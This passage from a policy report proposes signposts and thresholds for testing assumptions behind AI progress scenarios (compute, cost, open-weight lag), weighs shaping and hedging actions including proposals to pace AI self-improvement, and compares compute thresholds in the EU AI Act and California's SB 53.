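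The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning is approaching its limits and that developers will have to rely on more inference. Users would then pay for the gains each time they ran the model, whereas developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over many users. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly once a model has reached it. A high token count on the newest model may therefore be temporary. The split between training and inference compute can also mislead, since developers might disagree about where to count the compute that one model uses to generate training data for another.

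### A leading system that is not a language model

All the numbers in the scenario come from experience with language models, so a different kind of system could make them irrelevant. It might need far less compute, or chips of another design. The current leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.2, is a language model.

The proposed threshold is a system without a language model at its core that scores within five points of the record. Five points is the gap between the two most recent records, so such a system would be about as strong as the previous leader. The agency should decide beforehand what "at its core" means, because developers already combine language models with search, image models and other software. One workable rule is that a language model is not at a system's core if the system could still do most of the index's tasks without it.

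The index consists largely of tests that language models can take, so it could miss a new paradigm that starts in robotics or laboratory science. But success in one field isn't enough to cross the threshold. Biologists already use specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Epoch AI finds that they acknowledge such tools in preprints slightly more often than they acknowledge language models. The agency could ask an outside researcher to look each quarter for systems that are spreading from one field to several. The signpost may still give little warning, because a developer could keep a new kind of system private until it is competitive.

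### Computing power sold

Larger training runs need more chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The proposed threshold is that chips sold over four quarters add less than twice the computing power added in the previous four. Each dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier, so growth of 2.5 times a year requires spending to rise by 68 per cent, while growth of 2 times requires a rise of 34 per cent. Crossing the threshold would mean that growth in spending had halved, unless chips had stopped improving. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, AI agents' time horizons would then grow about a quarter more slowly.

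A full year of sales matters because quarterly figures can dip between chip generations. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so buyers may have been waiting for them. Counting chips instead of computing power would also mislead. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in its third fiscal quarter than in its second, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster.

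A global total can also hide a regional shortage. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A scenario with a Chinese company at the frontier therefore needs its own signpost. One current reading is Epoch AI's estimate that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

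### Capacity to run agents

A scenario with millions of AI researchers also needs enough chips for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

The 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold figures differ mainly because they measure different kinds of performance. Epoch AI calculates computing power from the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second. But a language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights and its stored record of the text so far from memory, so the parts of the chip that do arithmetic can be idle for much of that time. The index behind the 4.6-fold figure, which Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore also includes memory and communication between chips. The 2.5-fold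 figure for sales also covers only new chips, but this explains little of the gap, since the computing power of the whole stock grew at almost the same rate.

Nvidia gives an extreme example of how far the measures can diverge. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, writes that memory capacity per chip rose only about 3 per cent from the company's Blackwell Ultra generation to Vera Rubin, while agent work per dollar rose up to 30-fold. The 30-fold figure is the vendor's best case, and Nvidia attributes the gain to designing its chips, networks and software together.

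The 2.5-fold figure is therefore the better test of whether developers can train much larger models, and the 4.6-fold figure of whether they can run many copies. Stewart reports an estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents at once, or almost 2 billion agents on cheaper models. By that estimate, a scenario with a few million agents is well within the available capacity.

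The proposed threshold is less than threefold growth in agent capacity in the year to mid-2027. Growth of about 2.6-fold would only match the past year's growth in arithmetic capacity, and the additional gains from memory, communication and new designs would have nearly disappeared. But one year's growth is a weak basis for a trend, and the first year may have been unusually good.

The measure also covers only supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than inference capacity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. World capacity, growing 4.6-fold a year, doubles every five and a half months. Elmeleegy adds that memory is becoming scarcer and more expensive. High prices could therefore limit the use of agents even if this signpost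 never reaches its threshold.

### The largest sites and their electricity

The world could have enough chips without having enough at any one site. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Tennessee holds the record, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the trend continues, the record will reach about 6 million by January 2028, but the largest planned site that Epoch AI lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million.

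The example scenario requires a training run 100 times larger than today's largest by autumn 2029. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026. If it is the baseline, the new run needs 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 5 million H100s for nine months, so a site of that size would have to be ready by the beginning of 2029. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so construction would have to start around now.

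The proposed threshold is met if, by the end of March 2027, no site is on course to reach 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2029. Expanding Hyperion by about a third would be enough to reach that size. This signpost gives almost two years' warning, which is unusually long for AI. It would give a false alarm if developers learned to spread one run efficiently over several distant sites. It could also miss a failure, since an owner may use a giant site for inference or rent parts of it to different customers. If companies have already trained larger models than Grok 4 without disclosing it, the hundredfold run needs a larger site.

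Limited access to electricity could delay or stop such sites. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres worldwide would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports the IEA's finding that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. An announcement is therefore weak evidence that a site will open, and a count of planned sites should include only those with a grid connection or their own power supply.

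A rough calculation shows that the IEA's projection also conflicts with compute continuing to grow at its recent rate. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA attributes three quarters of the projected increase to AI. AI's share of the increase is 386 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts running continuously. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s running on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then would need about 22 gigawatts. Adding 44 gigawatts would triple AI's electricity supply in five years, which is 1.25-fold growth a year.

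OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt grew about 1.3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. If the whole industry matched that and AI used no more electricity than the IEA projects, total compute could grow only about 1.6-fold a year until 2030, compared with 2.6-fold recently. Starting from the chips that were running, instead of all those sold, raises the result to at most 1.8-fold. So unless chip efficiency improves much faster, either AI will use more electricity than the IEA projects or compute growth will slow well before 2030. The IEA's projection reflects current policies and is not a physical limit, but a scenario that extends the compute trend should explain where the additional electricity comes from.

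### Whether developers can afford the next run

The cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. This roughly matches the yearly growth in training compute (5-fold) divided by the yearly improvement in chips (1.49-fold), which is about 3.4. If the largest run today costs $1 billion, the top of the range that Sarma and colleagues give, the largest run in three years will cost about $43 billion at this rate.

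Revenue has also grown quickly. Stewart puts annualised revenue in October 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. A $1 billion run would therefore cost only 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue and 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's.

The proposed threshold is a final training run that costs more than 10 per cent of the developer's annualised revenue. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If that share still holds, a developer whose final run costs 10 per cent of revenue is spending all its revenue on research compute, before it pays for salaries or for serving customers. If costs rise 3.5-fold and revenue doubles each year, Anthropic would reach the threshold in 3.3 years and OpenAI in 2.5. The scenario's hundredfold run is 2.9 years away, so at that rate of revenue growth Anthropic could afford it but OpenAI could not.

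The companies that build the data centres face a larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost ten times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cloud companies pay for much of it from their other businesses, which may no longer generate enough cash. Anthropic's finances look healthier. Epoch AI puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 60 per cent of its revenue at the October rate. The agency should read this signpost together with the cloud companies' spending plans, the measure in the template for step 3, because a developer might be able to afford a training run but find nobody willing to build the data centre for it.

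Annualised revenue can mislead because it scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, and the rate of sales may change. The cost figure is also an outside estimate.

### The price of a fixed capability

An AI system that can do research is of limited use if it costs far more than its results are worth. Suppose such a system appears at the end of 2027 but has to become 100 times cheaper before developers use it widely. Whether its price falls that far by the end of 2030 depends heavily on which estimate of how fast prices fall is right.

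Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a difficult science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

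Two other studies found slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined list prices from 86 providers with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in price per year | Years to become 100 times cheaper |
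|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | 92% (13-fold) | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prices on one marketplace, adjusted for capability | 70% (3.3-fold) | 3.8 |
| Zhu | List prices per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 40% (1.7-fold) | 9.0 |

The estimates differ largely because a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves much more than the market average shows. Sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model. Zhang and colleagues find, as does Zhu, that the decline comes from new models, which offer more capability at a similar price. For a scenario about AI companies automating their own research, the price of the cheapest adequate model is the more relevant measure, since those companies can switch at once.

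But Zhu gives reasons to doubt that any fast decline is secure. His index did not fall from January to July 2026. When he removed six benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the estimated decline was much slower under two of his three statistical treatments. He also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, though his task data covered too few models to test Epoch's finding.

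The proposed threshold is a fall in cost of less than fivefold in a year, measured by Roodman and Bye's method, because becoming 100 times cheaper in three years requires a 4.6-fold fall each year. The agency should average over capabilities of different ages, because a sample of old ones could cross the threshold while new ones were still getting cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

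One reader of their article pointed out that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected its full cost to fall much more slowly. Another noted that investors have covered AI companies' losses, so some of the decline may be a subsidy that will end. The agency could watch for this by checking whether prices rise when a developer's funding tightens.

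### The lead over open-weight models

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. If these models quickly catch up with those of the leading companies, the companies have less time to earn back what they spent on training, and investors may stop paying for larger runs. The scenario assumes that the companies keep their lead long enough to avoid this.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) put the general lag at a year or less for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

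The proposed threshold is a lag of less than three months, in two fields, for two generations of models in a row. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rivals. A free alternative released within three months would therefore compete with the model during its best-earning period.

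A short lag might still do little financial harm. OpenRouter's market grew so fast that a typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, despite its much smaller share. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. Six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, together earn only about a tenth as much as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stewart. So the leaders still earn most of the revenue, even though the lag is only 6 to 7 months.

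The lag also determines how long an agency that tests models has between first finding a dangerous ability in a closed model and having to deal with it in an open one. In cybersecurity, that is currently about half a year. Once people can download a model with such an ability, the agency can no longer rely on the model's developer to restrict access. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

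### The complete set

Epoch AI publishes most of these measures. The readings for computing power sold and agent capacity both rely on its estimates of chip sales, so they are not independent. All thresholds in the table are proposals for the example scenario.

| Assumption | Measure and publisher | Latest reading | Proposed threshold | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm: compute still buys gains on unfamiliar tasks | Models graded on real research work, Epoch AI | No model met the employee standard, November 2026 | Still none by the end of 2027 | One group's tasks; does not isolate the effect of compute |
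| Paradigm: reinforcement learning still gives cheap gains | Its share of training compute, from developers | No current public figure | Half of a leading model's training compute | Developers may count compute differently |
| Paradigm: language models stay in the lead | Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI | A language model leads with 174, November 2026 | Another kind of system within 5 points of the record | Tests suit language models |
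| Compute: chip supply supports larger runs | Computing power sold, Epoch AI | 2.5-fold growth a year, October 2026 | Less than 2-fold over four quarters | Lulls between chip generations |
| Compute: there is capacity for millions of agents | Agent inference capacity, Epoch AI | 4.6-fold growth in a year, November 2026 | Less than 3-fold in the year to mid-2027 | Ignores demand |
| Compute: one site can hold the hundredfold run | Largest data centres, Epoch AI; grid limits, IEA | 1.5 million H100-equivalents; 3.7 million planned for January 2028 | By March 2027, no site on course for 5 million by January 2029 | Runs spread over several sites; projects without power |
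| Cost: developers can pay for larger runs | Training cost, Epoch AI; revenue, Epoch AI | Cost up 3.5-fold a year; a $1 billion run is 1.5% to 2.5% of revenue, October 2026 | More than 10% of revenue | Outside estimates of cost; annualised revenue |
| Cost: new capabilities soon become cheap | Cost of a fixed benchmark score, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold fall a year, September 2026 | Less than 5-fold in a year | Leaves out checking and subsidies |
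| Cost: leaders have time to recover training costs | Lag of open-weight models, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, October 2026 | Less than 3 months in two fields, for two generations | A short lag may not reduce revenue |

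## Steps 4 and 5: shaping actions, hedging actions and when to take them

Signposts show when an assumption is weakening, but detecting this doesn't protect anyone by itself. In steps 4 and 5, the team works out its shaping and hedging actions and decides which ones it needs to start now.

### One assumption, two kinds of action

The agency in the running example needs time to get hospitals and power companies to repair their software before attackers can download a model that breaks into it. Its plan therefore depends on the lag of open-weight models:

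*Through 2030, open-weight models stay at least three months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.*

A shaping action would aim to preserve the lag. For example, the agency could press for a law requiring AI companies to secure their model weights, since the lag would end immediately if thieves published a stolen frontier model. A hedging action would prepare for the lag to end. The agency could help hospitals replace software that its suppliers no longer patch, so that fewer attacks would succeed if open-weight models caught up.

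People have to agree on whether they want the assumption to hold before they can choose a shaping action. Many researchers and small companies would welcome a shorter lag because it would give them better models, so their shaping actions would aim to shorten it. According to *Assumption-Based Planning*, groups in the Army 21 workshop found it surprisingly hard to agree whether a changed world would be good or bad for the Army. Hedging doesn't require that agreement, because even someone who hopes for a shorter lag has a reason to replace the hospitals' software.

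Hedging requires the team to picture the failure in detail and separate what it must do beforehand from what can wait. The 1993 report illustrates this with a picnic that rain might spoil. Clearing a space indoors is a hedge because the organisers do it while the weather is still dry. Carrying the table inside can wait until the rain starts, so it is part of the response.

### Who can shape a technical assumption

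Shaping requires some control over whatever would make the assumption fail. For technical assumptions, a few kinds of organisation have most of that control.

| Who | What they can influence | Examples of shaping actions |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Compute, cost and the spread of models | Subsidise chip factories, speed up grid connections, restrict exports |
| AI developers | Paradigm and their own pace | Fund research on other kinds of system, delay a training run |
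| Chip makers | Compute and the cost of inference | Add factory capacity, design chips with more memory |
| Investors and research funders | Cost and neglected paradigms | Finance data centres, pay for work that companies ignore |

Even these organisations can't shape every assumption. A developer can't make a scaling law continue, for example, though it can pay for the experiments that show whether it does.

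Most people who write scenarios work at think tanks, universities or charities, and control none of the things in the table. The Army had the same difficulty with one of its worlds. Workshop participants easily found shaping actions to protect long-range weapons, because the Army could direct research money, but they struggled to find them for the Army's role in global stability, because the Army controlled so little of it.

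Scenario writers do have one indirect shaping action, which is to publish. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change the future they describe by attracting money and talent or by alarming regulators. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, became a target for the whole industry, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". But an author can't control how readers react. A scenario written to persuade governments to slow AI down might persuade investors to speed it up, so a small organisation would be unwise to rely on publication to protect it against a failed assumption.

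### An attempt to shape the pace of AI

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the process by which AI helps build better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

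Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The example scenario partly depends on the assumption that AI-driven research will keep accelerating, and the speed limit is a shaping action against that assumption.

Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay freed staff for security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. But a single developer can only slow itself. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, reports that Amodei wants the rules in law because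 nothing else would bind every company. He also suggests giving the government power to block training or releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas.

Critics disagree about whether the plan does too much or too little. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls it regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), meaning that established companies would benefit from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks had already argued in September for disciplining AI companies through product liability instead of an approval regime. Liability would let each company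 choose its own pace and make it pay for harm afterwards, so it would be little use against a harm too large for any company to pay for.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the waits are far too short. If six more generations of models remain before humans lose the ability to stop AI, a 14-day wait for each adds only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that nothing else improves during the wait, when a developer could continue its research with older models. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

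Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sees the reliance of Amodei's plan on a domestic slowdown as its main weakness. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

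Two weeks before the essay appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. A waiting period of a specified number of days is at least a partial answer. But a regulator would still have to decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities and what counts as using one model to improve another.

The waiting period could also weaken the agency's assumption about open-weight models. If American developers lose 60 to 90 days with every generation while Chinese developers of open-weight models lose none, a six-month lead could disappear within two or three generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the leaders could keep working in other ways, and followers who learn from the leaders' models would have less to copy. Still, a team that chooses a shaping action should check which other assumptions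 on its list the action would weaken.

### Shaping the spread of AI

Governments can use export controls to shape who gets AI technology and how fast it develops. Amodei recalls urging the United States, in his previous essay, to maintain such controls while working with China on AI safety. Controls can also apply to models. For example, a country whose companies release strong open-weight models could require them to get a licence before releasing a new one abroad.

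If licensing delayed those releases, the lag behind closed models would grow and the agency's assumption would become safer. But if licences were quick and easy to get, the delay might be small. The controls also couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. And unless they covered online access, a foreign attacker might still use a restricted model through a website.

The agency would also have no influence over another country's rules. That country could tighten them, relax them or grant exceptions for reasons unrelated to the safety of foreign hospitals. The agency should therefore monitor any such controls and plan its hedges in case the controls don't last.

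### When to act

Dewar and colleagues concede that taking every shaping and hedging action at once is "not necessarily an incorrect response", but few organisations would have the resources to do it. They identify the actions that can't wait by asking how soon the assumption could fail, how well the organisation can foresee the failure, and how long the action takes to have an effect.

If a signpost will give enough warning to complete the action, the organisation can wait for the signpost. If there will be no warning, it can still wait as long as the action would work quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise, it should consider acting in the current planning cycle.

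An appendix to the 1993 report adds that planners should work backwards from the earliest plausible failure. Let F be the time until that failure, W the warning that the signpost gives before it, and L the lead time of the action. If L is no greater than W, the organisation can wait for the signpost. If L is greater than W, the signpost will come too late, and the organisation has to start by

F − L

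whether or not it has seen a warning.

Suppose open-weight models could catch up in 12 months at the earliest, the signpost would give 6 months' warning, and replacing the hospitals' old software would take 18 months. Then F − L is 12 − 18, or −6 months. The agency should have started six months ago, so it should start now.

| When the agency starts | When the software is ready | Time exposed if the assumption fails at month 12 |
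|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 18 | 6 months |
| When the signpost appears, in month 6 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| When the assumption fails, in month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |

Even if the agency starts immediately, the hospitals will be exposed for six months if the failure comes at the earliest possible date. The agency should therefore also look for quicker measures, such as replacing the most dangerous software first or disconnecting old machines from the internet.

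When to start depends on how soon the assumption could fail and how long the action takes. If the earliest failure were 36 months away, the signpost would still give too little warning, but the agency could start as late as month 18. An action that took only 2 months, such as preparing alerts for hospitals, could wait for the signpost in either case.

The lead time has to include the time needed to get money and permission. In the Army's planning system of the early 1990s, planners could not affect the budget for the next two years, so they could only fund actions in the period after that. If the agency needs 12 months to get funding approved, its 18-month replacement programme takes 30 months in total.

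Dewar and colleagues treat warning as either available or not, but an assumption can fail without its signpost appearing. The illustrative signpost in step 3 appeared in only 70 per cent of failures, so an organisation that waits for it has a 30 per cent chance of getting no warning if the assumption fails, even when the lead time is short. If the action needs few resources, the organisation may as well take it now.

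### How far ahead to look

Lead times also determine how far ahead the exercise needs to look. Planners can ignore a failure if it is so far off that they could start every useful response later. The planning horizon therefore needs to be no longer than the longest lead time of any action the organisation might take.

In RAND's example, one assumption is safe for 25 years and the response to its failure takes 8. The response can wait 17 years, so that assumption lies outside the exercise. Another assumption is safe for 20 years, but its hedge takes all 20 and must begin today, which sets the planning horizon at 20 years.

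If the agency's slowest action takes three years, then in December 2026 it can set aside any failure that could not happen before December 2029. It would need its current planning horizon, the end of 2030, only for an action that takes about four years, such as getting a new law passed and building the organisation to enforce it.

This rule is awkward to apply because a team needs a horizon in step 2 to judge which assumptions are vulnerable, but doesn't know the lead times until steps 4 and 5. Dewar and colleagues suggest starting with a tentative horizon, which the organisation's leaders can adjust if the team finds an urgent failure beyond it or finds nothing near its far end that requires action.

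### Building a failed-assumption world

To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend writing a description of a world in which the assumption has failed. In RAND's experience, a vivid situation produced more ideas than an abstract discussion among a group of leaders, and it drew in people with different points of view.

The world needs only enough detail to make the failure and its effects real to the people who have to respond. For the agency, it might begin like this:

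*In February 2028, a company publishes an open-weight model that can break into computer systems as well as any closed model. The agency first measured that ability in a closed model only five weeks earlier. Developers have restricted access to their closed models, as they promised, but attackers no longer need them. Hospitals are reporting break-ins faster than their suppliers can repair the software.*

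The story leaves out how the company caught up because the agency would respond in much the same way whether the company had a better algorithm or a stolen model. A developer trying to protect its lead would need that detail.

The team then replans the organisation for this world. RAND uses "response" to mean a general idea for dealing with the changed world and the main actions needed to carry it out. A response has to suit the world and be achievable. There will usually be several good ones, and the team doesn't have to choose between them. In the example, the agency might turn itself into an emergency repair service, or it might arrange for defenders to use each new closed model some weeks before anyone else, so that they can find and fix weaknesses first.

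Finally, the team asks which parts of each response have to begin now. Repair teams can't work quickly without a list of the software each hospital uses, and compiling it takes months. Giving defenders early access requires agreements with developers, who may be harder to persuade during a crisis. Compiling the list and making the agreements are therefore hedging actions. Sending out the repair teams can wait until the situation they are meant for arises.

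### Shell's hedge on the Troll gas field

The 1993 report's best example of hedging is how Shell handled the Troll gas platform, the investment that led the company to look for signs of Soviet reform, as discussed in step 3. Shell's planners called their scenario of reform and cheap Soviet gas "The Greening of Russia".

Shell made an extra effort to reduce the cost of the platform, so that the project could survive a lower price. If the price stayed high, the savings would add to its profit, so Shell didn't have to decide whether the price would fall.

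Shell also considered what would happen if the oil-exporting countries stopped acting together while conservation reduced demand. It decided not to invest too heavily in new oil fields or buy other oil companies at high prices. This went against the fashion of the late 1970s, when oil had been expensive for nearly ten years and companies were "drilling on Wall Street", buying competitors for their reserves. When prices fell, Shell could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

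Another of Shell's hedges was an oil trading system, which normally took years to design. Shell's planners had imagined a future in which oil became an ordinary commodity with wildly changing prices, and saw that the company could make money by trading it. Shell began early and had the system running by the time the oil price collapsed.

Dewar and colleagues took this history from Schwartz too, and they had to presume that Shell carried out some of the responses its planners had worked out. The example is still a useful model of a hedge, because the main action cost little and helped in both futures. An AI developer that finds cheaper ways to serve its models is in a similar position, since it gains if investors remain generous and is more likely to survive if they don't.

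One of Shell's actions is hard to classify. It began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a higher price. The 1993 report calls this shaping, but the new petrol would not have kept the world price of oil from falling. The research was therefore a hedge if the assumption is "oil prices stay high", and a shaping action only if the assumption is "Shell's petrol sells at a high price". The team may have to check the exact wording of an assumption to tell the two kinds of action apart.

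### How many worlds to write

A team with six ways for an assumption to fail might want to prepare for every combination of them. M pairs of an assumption and a way it could fail give

2^M − 1

combinations in which at least one failure happens. With six pairs that is 63, of which only six involve a single failure. If each of the nine assumptions in the signpost table had just one way to fail, there would be 511.

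Dewar and colleagues therefore take the pairs one at a time, which reduces 63 worlds to six. They grant that some failures could be worse together than apart, but they think examining every combination would paralyse the exercise.

Six worlds may still be too many, because replanning takes a lot of work. Dewar and colleagues report that businesses find more than six unwieldy, and that fewer than three suggests a lack of creativity. The right number also depends on the purpose. Two well-supported worlds might be enough for a decision that needs rigorous justification, while a dozen might suit a team exploring how uncertain the future is. If there are too many, the team can estimate how much work each response would take, divide that by the risk from step 2, and start with the lowest ratios. A world that takes two weeks to work through would come before an equally risky one that takes two months.

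### When failures are linked

Considering failures one at a time works well if they have separate causes, but many technical assumptions about AI could fail for the same reason. For example, if investors stopped funding AI companies, developers would buy fewer chips, so training compute would grow more slowly. They would also run fewer experiments and lay off researchers, so algorithms would improve more slowly.

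The formula from step 2 put the scenario's outcome 2.9 years away, assuming compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold a year. The table shows the delay if one or both rates fall to 2.5-fold a year.

| What fails | Years to the same capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute falls from 5 to 2.5 | 3.6 | 9 months |
| Algorithmic progress falls from 6 to 2.5 | 3.9 | 12 months |
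| Both fall to 2.5 | 5.3 | 29 months |

The separate delays add up to 21 months, but the joint delay is 29 months, because when only one rate falls, the other makes up part of the loss. A team that examined the two failures separately would have assumed each time that the other source of progress was still working.

Linked failures are also more likely to occur together than independent ones. Suppose each of the two assumptions has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail in 4 per cent of cases. But if three quarters of each assumption's risk comes from the same financing collapse, which has a 15 per cent chance, both fail in about 15 per cent of cases.

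RAND's rule allows a team to consider a particular combination as an exception if it can clearly show that the combination has effects that need special consideration. A shared cause is good evidence for an exception. The team should look for any event listed against several assumptions and write one world around it. For example, a single "financing collapse" world would replace separate worlds for slow compute growth and slow research.

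The hedges can differ too. If compute alone slows, the agency might wait for better algorithms to make up much of the difference. In a financing collapse, it might be able to hire experienced researchers who have just lost their jobs, or rent chips cheaply, but only if it already has permission to spend the money. Getting that permission in advance is a hedge the agency would have missed if it had considered only the separate worlds.

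### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws already depend on the assumption that the compute used to train an AI model tracks its capability. Legislators wanted to regulate the most capable models and needed a test that a developer could apply before release, so they chose training compute.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties, which include publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

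These thresholds have the same weakness as the one in the "Big AI" scenario, and it could matter quickly because better algorithms bring an estimated sixfold gain each year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, a developer could match that model with 10²⁶ FLOP after 0.9 years (ln 5 / ln 6) and with 10²⁵ after 2.2 years (ln 50 / ln 6). A model as capable as Grok 4 could therefore have fallen below California's threshold by mid-2026 and could fall below the European one by late 2027. These dates are rough because the estimates behind the sixfold figure vary widely.

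The thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, more developers will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with models far behind the frontier. Both laws include some protection against these failures, though the European law's is broader.

| If this happens | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A highly capable model falls below the threshold | The European Commission can designate it anyway, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users | No equivalent power |
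| A weak model exceeds the threshold | The developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk | Smaller companies escape the strictest duties |
| Developers move compute from pre-training to later training | The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| The threshold goes out of date | The Commission can change it without a new Act | A state department recommends changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides |

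The Commission's power to designate a model is the clearest hedge in the table. The compute threshold still covers ordinary cases, but the Commission can act when the assumption behind it fails, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The alert serves as a signpost. The Commission can also change the threshold, so anyone relying on the 10²⁵ figure should check that it is still in force.

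California's annual review is closer to a signpost than a hedge. If the department recommended a new definition at the start of 2027 and the legislature passed it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the old threshold would lose another factor of six during that year. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law matters for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Other legislatures could therefore copy the threshold without considering what to do when it fails.

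Neither total includes users' inference compute, although a model can do harder tasks with more of it. The Commission could still designate a model that relies on this compute because of its test results, but California would have to amend its law to cover it.

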